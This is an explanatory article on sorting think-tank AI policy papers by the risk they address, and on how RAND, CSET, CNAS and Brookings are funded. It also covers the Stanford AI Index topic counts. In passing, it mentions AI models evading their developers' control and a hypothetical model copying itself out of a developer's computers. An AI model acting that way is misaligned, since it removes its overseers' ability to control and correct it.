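# Classifying think-tank and policy research on AI by the risk it addresses

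## What is being sorted, and why the shares matter

A think tank is an organisation outside the legislature and the executive that produces research and advice to inform public policy. Think tanks in the United States and Europe publish hundreds of papers on artificial intelligence (AI) a year, on topics as varied as biased hiring software, semiconductor subsidies, military drones and the chance that AI systems escape human control. Sorting these papers by the risk each one addresses gives an overview of them. A simple scheme has four categories: present harms, competitiveness, national security and frontier catastrophic risk. A category's share is the number of documents in it divided by a stated total. People cite these shares, or guesses at them, when they disagree about which dangers deserve money and attention.

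### Think tanks and their papers

Scholars disagree about what a think tank is. Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, trace the disagreement largely to national differences. Anglo-American institutes are usually non-governmental organisations, while some in Europe and Asia belong to a government, a political party or a company. James McGann's definition, in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), includes party, university and government bodies so long as they are permanent. The Congressional Research Service, which works exclusively for the US Congress, is a think tank under this definition but not under one that excludes legislative bodies. The choice of definition therefore determines which documents are counted.

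Kent Weaver's *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989) described three models that later scholars adopted: the contract researcher, the advocacy tank and the "university without students", a scholarly institute that does no teaching. For AI policy it helps to add the university centre. Contract research organisations, such as RAND, study questions that government agencies pay them to answer. University centres, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draw on their university's staff and resources. Generalist institutes, such as Brookings, cover a broad range of policy and give their scholarly researchers a large say in the agenda. Advocacy institutes, such as the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, start from a political outlook and write short briefs to win a current argument.

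Many institutes fit none of these models neatly, as McGann concedes in the Brookings chapter. He also says that many contract studies become public only if the agency that paid for them agrees. Any count of published papers therefore misses some of this work, and probably misses the most in defence.

The items to sort are policy papers, meaning reports, briefs or articles that address a public issue and make recommendations to policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted such papers using nearly the same test and included blog posts that passed it. Because the definition requires recommendations, a careful description of Chinese chip output that offers no advice would not qualify, however useful an official might find it.

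Academics write papers first for other researchers, who usually review them before publication and judge them by what they add to knowledge. Think tanks write to change policy and promote their work accordingly. The two overlap, since many think tanks do both kinds of research that Stone and Ladi distinguish: reflective research "on" policy, and research "for" policy, which is done to find out whether a given measure works or will work.

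Policy papers can only make recommendations, but these may lead to binding laws. California's 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that credit an expert working group with sound principles for AI policy. That group was a temporary commission, so it would not count as a think tank under McGann's definition, although its report was otherwise a policy paper.

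Lobbying material is harder to separate from think-tank research. Lobbyists argue for an interest and think tanks claim to offer research, but advocacy institutes mostly repackage existing research with their own slant. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) treats think tanks as intermediaries that turn expertise into something political actors can use. It distinguishes the supply of this knowledge from officials' demand for it, and a count of policy papers measures only the supply.

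### The four categories

Present harms are damage that AI systems in use already do to people, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud or unsafe products. For example, a hypothetical brief might find that a county's benefit-fraud software wrongly flags immigrant families more often than others, and recommend a right of appeal to a human official. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Several of its domains, including discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, and misinformation, cover much of what policy writers mean by present harms. The match is imperfect because the database records whether a risk arises before or after a system is deployed, and a risk that arises after deployment may still be decades away.

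Competitiveness means concern with a country's or region's economic and technological position in AI. It differs from the other categories because the danger is having too little AI or buying it from someone else. A report in this category might compare how long data centres in France and Texas wait for a grid connection, and urge the European Union to speed up permits so that European firms can train their models at home.

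National security covers threats to a state from rivals, armed groups or criminals, and military and intelligence uses of AI. A paper in this category might examine how a rival navy could use AI to find submarines, then recommend more spending on decoys.

Frontier catastrophic risk is the risk that the most capable AI systems cause or enable harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. A made-up example is a paper that asks whether the next generation of models could copy themselves out of a developer's computers and recommends outside testing before release.

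California has put a version of this last category into law, and the statute in AGORA shows how much a precise definition has to specify. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
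- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover a lawful American weapon system, however many people the weapon kills. A paper about that weapon would fit better under national security. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) contrasts the risks the statute covers with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

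The vocabulary of AI risk tends to obscure the difference between an event with fifty casualties and human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found both critics and proponents using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential" for human extinction. Frontier catastrophic risk is a broader category, which includes a paper on an AI-assisted epidemic that kills thousands even if the paper never mentions extinction.

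### Why people want the shares

The most practical reason the shares matter is that they can guide funding. A grantmaker that wants its next dollar to have a large effect looks for serious problems that few others work on. Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long used neglectedness as one of its criteria for choosing causes. If only a small share of policy research addresses catastrophic risk, that looks like a reason to fund more research on it.

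Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, often name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about that risk may make poverty, global health or climate change relatively better uses of resources. A count of papers can help show whether the risk is neglected, but not how likely the catastrophe is. Even as evidence of neglect it is loose, because 5% of a large literature could be plenty or far too little depending on how serious the danger is.

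Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe two camps, AI ethics and AI safety, that struggle over scarce resources such as public attention and funding. In their account, AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mainly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. For researchers who study the field, measuring how much each camp writes is a first step towards judging which is winning, or whether they are really competing.

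Critics of catastrophic-risk work suspect that it draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their case as the "Distraction Argument". The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: hype and investment grow; technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation; companies steer discussion towards the future; and politicians legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true.

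Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused the hype and investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They also note that academics, politicians and civil-society figures signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the reply is not neutral, but its objection about causation is fair.

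*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes an experiment on the public. The University of Zurich reported that people stayed aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This finding does not carry over easily to think tanks, because although a person can worry about two things at once, an institute with ten researchers has to choose what they work on.

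So both sides turn to how much institutes write, but a falling share of papers on present harms doesn't necessarily mean that work on other risks is crowding out such papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that think tanks publish 100 papers on AI in one year, 40 of them on present harms, and 200 papers two years later, 60 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number of papers on present harms has risen by half. Calling this crowding out assumes that the number would have risen further without the new work on other risks. Shares can't confirm this, because nobody observed what would have happened without it.

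### From documents to a share

Counting the research and comparing the result with funding takes five steps, and a different choice at any of them can change the answer.

1. Choose the institutions and documents. The list of institutions and document types from which the count draws is its sampling frame. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to build one for academic work. For AI ethics they took the proceedings of two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier dataset with papers from 35 laboratories and various individual authors. They left out blog posts, which usually lack usable metadata, although safety researchers often discuss their newest work on blogs. The same rule can thus cost one camp more than the other.

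2. Write a codebook, the rules that tell a reader or a language model which category a document belongs to. Keywords alone will not do. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A codebook also has to say whether each document gets exactly one category (single-label coding) or as many as apply (multi-label coding). A paper on terrorists who use AI to design a virus could reasonably count as national security, as frontier catastrophic risk, or as both.

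3. Label the documents. A coder, who may be a person or a language model, applies the codebook to each one. How much the coder reads matters too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worked from titles and abstracts, which is sensible for thousands of papers, but a long policy report may keep its main worry for the recommendations at the back.

4. Compute the share. The arithmetic is trivial and the choice of total is not. Take an invented set of 200 AI papers, of which 30 deal with frontier catastrophic risk and 80 address no risk at all. The category's share is 15% of all the papers, or 25% of the 120 that address some risk. Counting labels or pages instead of documents would give other figures again.

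5. Relate the shares to funding. This means matching what an institute writes to who paid for it, and the match needs care. Donors increasingly tie their money to particular projects, as the Brookings chapter observed a decade ago, which gives a rich donor a chance to set the research agenda. But a donor may also seek out an institute that already writes about the donor's favourite subject. Either way the money and the topic appear together.

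### Quality and influence

A share gives every document the same weight, so a brief that an intern assembled in a week counts as much as a two-year study unless the codebook screens for quality, which requires further judgements. Stone and Ladi describe think-tank analysis as ranging from highly scholarly to openly partisan, with vastly different standards. A category's share could grow just because its authors prefer short papers and so publish more of them.

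The volume of research also does not show its influence on policy. As Todd Moss writes in *What is Think Tank impact?*, "Meetings and pubs are outputs, not impact." Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) reached a similar view in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* after interviewing think-tank staff around the world. Many institutes track their number of publications, but that number is only a proxy for impact, and often an unreliable one. Impact is difficult to measure because of what they call the attribution problem. Policy changes slowly and many people try to influence it, so isolating the effect of one paper, or even one institute, is hard or impossible. None of their interviewees claimed to have a measurement system that was useful in all cases.

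Visible use of a paper can also mislead, because a government may cite a think tank to justify what it had already decided to do, a possibility Stone and Ladi take seriously. They also argue that an institute's lasting influence comes more from its people than from its publications. An analyst who moves to a ministry brings ideas from papers that nobody read, and counting documents does not capture that influence.

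## What the main institutes publish on AI and who pays for it

Almost any survey of American policy papers on AI would include RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Brookings. RAND, CSET and CNAS write mostly about national security and rivalry with China, while Brookings writes more about jobs, schools and regulation. Their sources of funding differ more than their subjects do. Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the money CSET has raised since 2019 but only a small part of RAND's income.

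### RAND

RAND is a contract research organisation that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from US government agencies. It studies many subjects, and much of its foundation money funds work unrelated to AI. For example, the Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a commitment of $2,317,020 for a 59-month study of automatic enrolment policies and student achievement. RAND's total foundation income is therefore a poor guide to who pays for its AI papers.

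RAND's papers on AI cover both military rivalry and catastrophe. In 2025 it published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, about AI that could match people at most mental tasks, and *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. RAND also helps test AI systems. *Canary* describes its joint project with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They are developing ways to evaluate the most capable models before release, and the project includes research on biosecurity.

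Canary's money came through the Audacious Project, through which several donors jointly fund large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million goes to METR. The remaining $21 million or so presumably goes to RAND. If so, it is twice RAND's largest single gift from Coefficient Giving, and someone searching for grants made to RAND by name could easily miss it.

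Coefficient Giving has made at least six gifts to RAND since April 2023, worth $32 million in all. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decides how to spend each one. According to Open Philanthropy, the name still on Coefficient Giving's older grant pages, he used the first gift, of $5.5 million, to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The largest gift, of $10.5 million, followed in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the same two uses for it, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists all four uses for another $2.5 million in May 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund much of what Coefficient Giving recommends.

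Some of this money pays for training people, not for papers. The China centre's papers may well belong under national security or competitiveness, but Coefficient Giving files all six gifts under "potential risks from advanced AI". Its labels reflect why it gave the money, so a coder who used them to classify the resulting work would misclassify some of it.

Spread over 2023 to 2025, $32 million is at most a few per cent of RAND's income. It must be a much larger share of RAND's spending on technology policy, where most of the gifts went. Other donors in the same field also give to RAND. Kindora, a website that compiles American grant records, lists $1 million in 2025 from Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs. The grant's stated purpose is to "fund charitable activities", the same purpose given for Founders Pledge's grants to several AI safety groups. Readers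 can't use such a general description to link a donor to a topic or a paper.

### CSET

CSET is a centre in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls it Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology, and says it quickly became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy. Its seven research teams cover military and other applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce, data, and China's acquisition of foreign technology.

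China runs through most of the year's highlights. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025), CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to learn how private Chinese companies work with the People's Liberation Army. The governance team did publish on how AI causes harm, and a closed-door workshop in the summer of 2025 dealt with the automation of AI research, the prospect that AI systems will do much of the work of building their successors. Helen Toner, who became interim executive director that September, named four priorities for 2026:

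- the American and Chinese technology ecosystems;
- the use of AI in national security;
- a project called ATLAS, which turns scientific papers into usable data;
- more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

The newest items on the publication list in September 2026 fit the first three priorities better than the fourth. Five of the twelve were translations of Chinese documents, such as a guide to the use of AI models in local government. CSET's *Reports* describes the other seven. *Tracking AI Chips* weighs methods for locating exported chips so that officials can catch smugglers. *Coalition Operations* covers AI that helps allied armed forces make decisions together, and a third report covers the slow approval of software for the US military. Two deal with scientific talent and chip-factory workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* examines what a country would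 gain by winning the AI race. The last describes a roundtable about linking publications to patents. None is mainly about present harms or frontier catastrophic risk.

Translations were just as common earlier. Ten items that CSET listed from spring 2025 included five translations, its own annual report, two papers on attack and defence in cyberspace, one on military decision-making and one on the research status of historically Black universities. Of ten items from early 2022, four were translations. The rest included congressional testimony, two briefs on subsidies and workers for chip factories, and a study by Toner and Ashwin Acharya of research on AI safety. Across the three periods, 14 of 32 items (44%) were translations. The true proportion could be quite different, because these items appear to be consecutive within three short periods and are not a random sample.

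Translations make no recommendations, so they fail the test for a policy paper. The test is also hard to apply to some of CSET's original work. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the centre does not advocate for policies, though its publications may include researchers' views on which actions would promote security. CSET also produces work other than documents. Its *Who We Are* mentions nearly 60 datasets, several public data tools, and a programme that makes grants to outside researchers for technical work, so CSET gives out funding as well as receiving it.

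CSET's money came at first mainly from Open Philanthropy. The funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the $55 million, five-year grant that launched the centre in January 2019. Open Philanthropy thought that national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race. It hoped that better-informed officials would take these dangers seriously. It also worried that attention to AI might bring regulation too early. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, then CSET's director, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

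Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and that August the funder committed another $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes the grant as general support, which means CSET could choose its own projects. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor as director, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the money gave researchers more freedom to look for the problems most relevant to Washington.

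Published totals for these grants differ slightly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, while the grant pages add up to $101.92 million. The newspaper probably left out a grant of $8 million from January 2021, since its figure equals the original $55 million plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced. It is unclear why CSET announced $42 million when the grant page for August 2021 gives $38.92 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, which is consistent with either total.

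CSET's donor list allows a rough estimate of Coefficient Giving's share of its funding. The list puts 29 other donors in size bands but gives no exact amounts. Assuming the bands cover all gifts since 2019, the other donors gave at most about $66 million, which makes Coefficient Giving's share about 61%. The low estimate counts the Hewlett Foundation at $5 million, CSET's figure for Hewlett's support of its AI and cybersecurity work over five years, and every other donor at the bottom of its band. That total is about $12 million, which makes the share about 90%. The list still uses Coefficient Giving's old name, Open Philanthropy, so it may omit recent gifts.

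CSET promised in its *2023 Annual Report* to diversify its funding. Coefficient Giving no longer appears among its donors in 2025, though CSET may still have been spending its earlier grants. The only donors who gave more than $1 million that year were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, each gave between $15,000 and $99,999. The chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Google.org therefore gave more than three times as much as those four companies combined.

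Hewlett gave between $100,000 and $999,999 that year. Like Coefficient Giving, it has shifted between kinds of support. Its earlier $5 million grant was for the CyberAI project, but the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $275,000 in October 2024 for the centre in general. Only the earlier grant can be linked to a particular set of papers.

### CNAS

CNAS is a bipartisan nonprofit that works only on national security and defence. It resembles a generalist institute with a narrower field, and most of its AI work comes from its Technology and National Security programme. In a note to supporters in *Investing in National Security*, Fontaine and Flournoy (2025) named AI, drone warfare and US-China technological competition as areas in which CNAS had deepened its work that year.

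Eight of the twenty newest reports listed under CNAS's *Reports* in September 2026 were about AI, including *The AGI Moment*, *Superpowers and AGI*, *Adversarial Distillation* and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*. Two of the eight, *Superpowers and AGI* and *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, don't carry the technology programme's label, so anyone who downloaded only that programme's reports would miss them. They would also get a report on quantum networking, which has the label but isn't about AI.

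Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) clearly belongs to the national-security category. Remler argues that advanced Chinese AI systems already threaten the United States, partly because they can contribute to cyberattacks. He also says that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Other CNAS staff do work that is closer to the catastrophic-risk category. Caleb Withers, a co-author of *Off Target* (2026), studies what the most capable models could do in biology and cyberspace, according to his biography in a CNAS report (2025).

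CNAS takes money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments. Its rules give it full control over the content of any work a donor funds, and every letter accepting a gift must include that condition. It also promises to spend gifts as donors wish, so a donor may choose the subject of a study but not its conclusions. CNAS names its donors once a year and accepts anonymous gifts only from individuals, as an exception.

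Companies can pay for a closer relationship with CNAS through its *Corporate Partnership Program*. For $35,000, a company gets two private briefings a year from CNAS experts. For $65,000, it gets four and may attend some of the research programmes' private discussions. For $125,000 or more, it gets six, and CNAS may invite it to nominate an executive to the board of advisers. These payments go to general operating costs, so nobody outside CNAS can match them to particular papers.

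Defence money was prominent in CNAS's funding in the financial year 2020, the most recent for which InfluenceWatch gives a donor table. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the US State Department each gave at least $500,000, as did two foundations, Quadrivium and Smith Richardson. InfluenceWatch belongs to the conservative Capital Research Center and calls CNAS progressive, a label CNAS would dispute, but its table copies CNAS's own disclosures. The figures may not describe CNAS today, and its relations with the government have since cooled. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reports that in 2026 the Defense Department barred service members from certain programmes and fellowships at several institutions, including CNAS. The decision concerned education and would not by itself end research funding.

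Coefficient Giving's main grant to CNAS was $5,149,398 over three years for AI policy and governance. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded narrower work. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, who later wrote *The AGI Moment*. It also gave CNAS $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance and $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to stop military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. The four grants total about $5.39 million.

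### Brookings

Brookings is a generalist institute and spreads its AI research over several departments. Its Center for Technology Innovation writes about regulation, privacy and bias, its metropolitan programme studies jobs and regional economies, and its education researchers study how chatbots affect learning. *Mapping the AI Economy* (2025) compares how ready American regions are for AI, which puts it under competitiveness. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) weighs AI's benefits and dangers for children and mostly concerns present harms. Brookings also has foreign-policy scholars who write about military AI and China, so any count of its work by risk depends heavily on which departments are included.

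Brookings gets its income from an endowment and from foundations, individuals, companies and governments. Like CSET, it lists donors by size band. Many of its technology articles include a note that a company they discuss, such as Google, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, gives Brookings general support. These notes are more helpful to readers than an annual list because they appear beside the argument the funding might affect. But a note about general support does not identify who paid for the article.

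### European institutes

European institutes are more specialized. Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), both in Brussels, write mostly about the economy and EU regulation. Governments, companies and other institutions fund Bruegel through membership fees, while CEPS combines membership fees with research contracts, many from EU bodies. The Berlin institute interface, called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024, works on semiconductors, cybersecurity and AI governance with money from foundations and public bodies.

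Two organisations concentrate on present harms. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 and remains its core funder. The institute studies how AI affects people in public services and daily life. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions in areas such as welfare, work and policing, and campaigns for rules on them. Because it combines research with campaigning, it fits the category of "advocacy institute" used for American think tanks.

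The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels writes about advanced AI and has proposed a large public European laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre. GovAI, a British institute that began at Oxford, specialises in frontier risk. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists risk management for the most capable models among its main lines of work, including frameworks for outside reviews of whether developers comply with safety rules. In a small European sample, replacing AlgorithmWatch with GovAI could change the result more than any trend in the literature.

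### Coefficient Giving's grants in detail

The table shows the larger grants to CSET, RAND and CNAS and how much freedom each gave the recipient. It leaves out the two smallest grants to CNAS.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Discretion | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch the centre, over five years | High, within its mission | Open Philanthropy |
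| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | High | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support over three years, particularly for security and AI | High | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | President decides | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China centre and research fund | President decides | Open Philanthropy |
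| RAND | 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | President decides | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | President decides | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | President decides | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Same four uses as in October 2023 | President decides | Good Ventures |
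| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | Low | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | Medium | Open Philanthropy |

Including the two small CNAS grants, the total is about $139.3 million, of which CSET received 73%. The largest grants also give institutes the most freedom in how to spend them. They are hard to trace to particular publications because a general grant helps pay for everything an institute does, including translations and rent.

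Matheny himself allocated Coefficient Giving's gifts to RAND, and the grant pages list the uses he chose. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had been impressed with his work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its initial support for CSET had also depended on him. Its apparent preference for certain institutes may therefore partly reflect confidence in one person.

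Combining these figures with tax records risks counting the same money twice. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, another compilation of grant records, lists $1,533,869 from Good Ventures to CNAS in 2023 for "AI policy and governance". This is very probably an instalment of the $5.1 million grant of July 2022.

### What institutes disclose

Most institutes name their donors but don't say what each donor funded. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), from another Washington think tank, groups donors into bands by amount. The top band, for $1 million and above, includes Coefficient Giving, the Defense Department, the State Department and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates. Amazon Web Services is in the band below. Because the top band has no upper limit, readers cannot tell whether Coefficient Giving or the Defense Department gave more, or work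 out either donor's share of the total.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, lists its foundation, company and government donors separately in *Our Donors*, with a threshold of $5,000. This makes it easier to see how much an institute relies on each kind of donor. However, the lists combine project funding with unrestricted gifts and endowment contributions, and only project funding is directly connected to a set of papers.

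The best disclosure for matching papers to funders is a line in the paper itself. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), states that the Future of Life Institute paid for the report and its associated meetings, so a coder can record that funder next to the report's category without guessing. If most institutes did the same, comparing funding and topics would be fairly simple. General support would remain a problem, because it pays for papers that name no particular funder.

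Money from the AI industry also reaches think tanks indirectly. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A donor list that names Coefficient Giving would show neither this connection nor how much future giving depends on the industry's success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all American philanthropy, not just Coefficient Giving, and think tanks would get only a small fraction of the money.

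### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture and a critic of what she calls AI doom, made the best-known attempt to add up the funding. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier estimate that a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

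Her October 2026 map has a much larger total of $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion (71%) comes from Coefficient Giving. The total combines grants already made, transfers between organisations and projections of future spending. If a donor gives $1 million to a charity that passes it on to a think tank, a map that adds both payments shows $2 million, but the think tank has only $1 million to spend. Projected money may never arrive. The difference between the old estimate and the new total therefore doesn't measure how fast funding has grown.

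The map also covers the whole network of organisations concerned with existential risk, including technical research groups, training programmes and campaigners as well as think tanks. Coefficient Giving committed $139.3 million to CSET, RAND and CNAS, about 7% of the sum the map attributes to this funder. Part of that money paid for training, data tools and work on China.

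## The Stanford AI Index count of policy papers, 2018 to 2022

The best direct evidence of what American policy papers on AI are about comes from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). For the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions, HAI tracked dozens of organisations, including RAND, CSET, Brookings and CNAS, and sorted their papers by topic. The results are out of date, since the newest papers counted are from 2022. HAI also sorted papers by subject rather than by danger, and its topics can't be regrouped to show what share of papers addressed frontier catastrophic risk.

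### Organisations and documents

The series began in Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), which gives two sizes for its first list of organisations. The main text gives 42: 27 think tanks, policy institutes and academic centres, nine civil-society groups, and six companies and consultancies. The appendix gives 36 but names all 42, possibly because the lower figure leaves out the six companies and consultancies. Both later editions give 36 as the size of the earlier list.

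Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) extended the list to 55 organisations, and the 2023 edition kept it unchanged. The 55 consist of:

- 19 think tanks and policy institutes, among them RAND, Brookings, CNAS, CSIS and the Heritage Foundation;
- 14 university institutes and research programmes, among them CSET and HAI itself;
- nine civil-society groups and associations, such as Amnesty International;
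- nine companies and consultancies, such as OpenAI, Google and McKinsey;
- four government agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The appendix actually names five government bodies, though HAI may have treated the Congressional Research Service as part of the Library of Congress, to which it belongs. By that list, the expansion added 14 names, and HAI classed only one, the National Security Institute, as a think tank. The others were five university bodies, five government bodies and three technology companies.

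The Index total therefore covers more than think tanks. Only 33 of the 55 organisations are think tanks or university institutes, and the published charts do not show how many papers came from each group. The list also has no organisation that works mainly on frontier catastrophic risk. GovAI may be absent because it is British, but the Future of Life Institute is American and is also missing.

The definition of a policy paper changed slightly over the series. In the 2021 edition, a paper had to focus on a specific policy issue related to AI and give policymakers clear recommendations. From 2022, it had to address issues related to AI and make specific recommendations. Research papers, reports, briefs and blog posts qualified under both versions. The later wording seems to allow, for example, a paper on hospital finance with one chapter and one recommendation on AI.

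Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* graded laws as having low, medium or high relevance to AI, because some laws mention AI only in passing. It had no such grade for policy papers.

### The 17 topics

Stanford HAI gave papers two kinds of topic label. A primary topic is a paper's main focus, and a secondary topic is a subtopic or an issue that the paper explores only briefly. The 17 topics, each with a set of keywords, stayed the same in all three editions. HAI first chose them to cover most of the discussion of AI in 2019 and 2020, and the keywords include "COVID-19".

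The table gives condensed keywords and the number of papers that had each topic as a primary topic in 2022. The counts below the top four follow the order of topics in Stanford HAI's chart, which runs from most papers to fewest. The last topic has no printed number, presumably because no paper had it as a primary topic.

| Topic | Keywords | Primary labels, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and regulation | Economy, finance, management and supply chains; antitrust, mergers and competition; telecoms; economic regulation; technical standards; self-driving vehicles | 107 |
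| Innovation and technology | Advances in AI; research and development; patents and other intellectual property; start-ups, entrepreneurship and innovation ecosystems; computer science and engineering | 90 |
| Government and public administration | Federal, state and local government; public-sector efficiency and effectiveness; government services, benefits and programmes; public works and transport | 82 |
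| Privacy, safety and security | Anonymity; GDPR (the EU's data-protection law); consumer protection; physical safety; human control; cybersecurity, encryption and hacking | 59 |
| Ethics | Transparency and accountability; explainability and interpretability; human values and human rights; sustainability; norms for decision-making | 39 |
| Equity and inclusion | Bias and discrimination; gender, race and disability; socioeconomic inequality; vulnerable populations | 34 |
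| International affairs and international security | International relations and trade; developing countries and humanitarian aid; warfare and autonomous weapons; regional and national security | 34 |
| Workforce and labour | Labour supply and demand; talent; immigration and migration; personnel economics; future of work | 30 |
| Democracy | Elections; rights, liberties and personal freedoms | 26 |
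| Health and biological sciences | Medicine, care, healthcare systems and insurance; drug discovery and biomedical research; health behaviour; COVID-19; global health | 13 |
| Justice and law enforcement | Civil, criminal and social justice; police and courts; public safety | 12 |
| Physical sciences | Chemistry, physics, astronomy, earth science | 9 |
| Education and skills | Early childhood, school and higher education; science and technology teaching; reskilling | 8 |
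| Energy and environment | Energy costs and markets; oil, gas and alternative energy; climate change, pollution and conservation | 4 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | Sociology, anthropology and ethnic studies; psychology and cognitive science; linguistics; geography and demography | 3 |
| Humanities | Arts, music and theatre; literature, language and classics; history, philosophy and religion; cultural studies | 1 |
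| Communications and media | Social media and media markets; disinformation and deepfakes | None printed |

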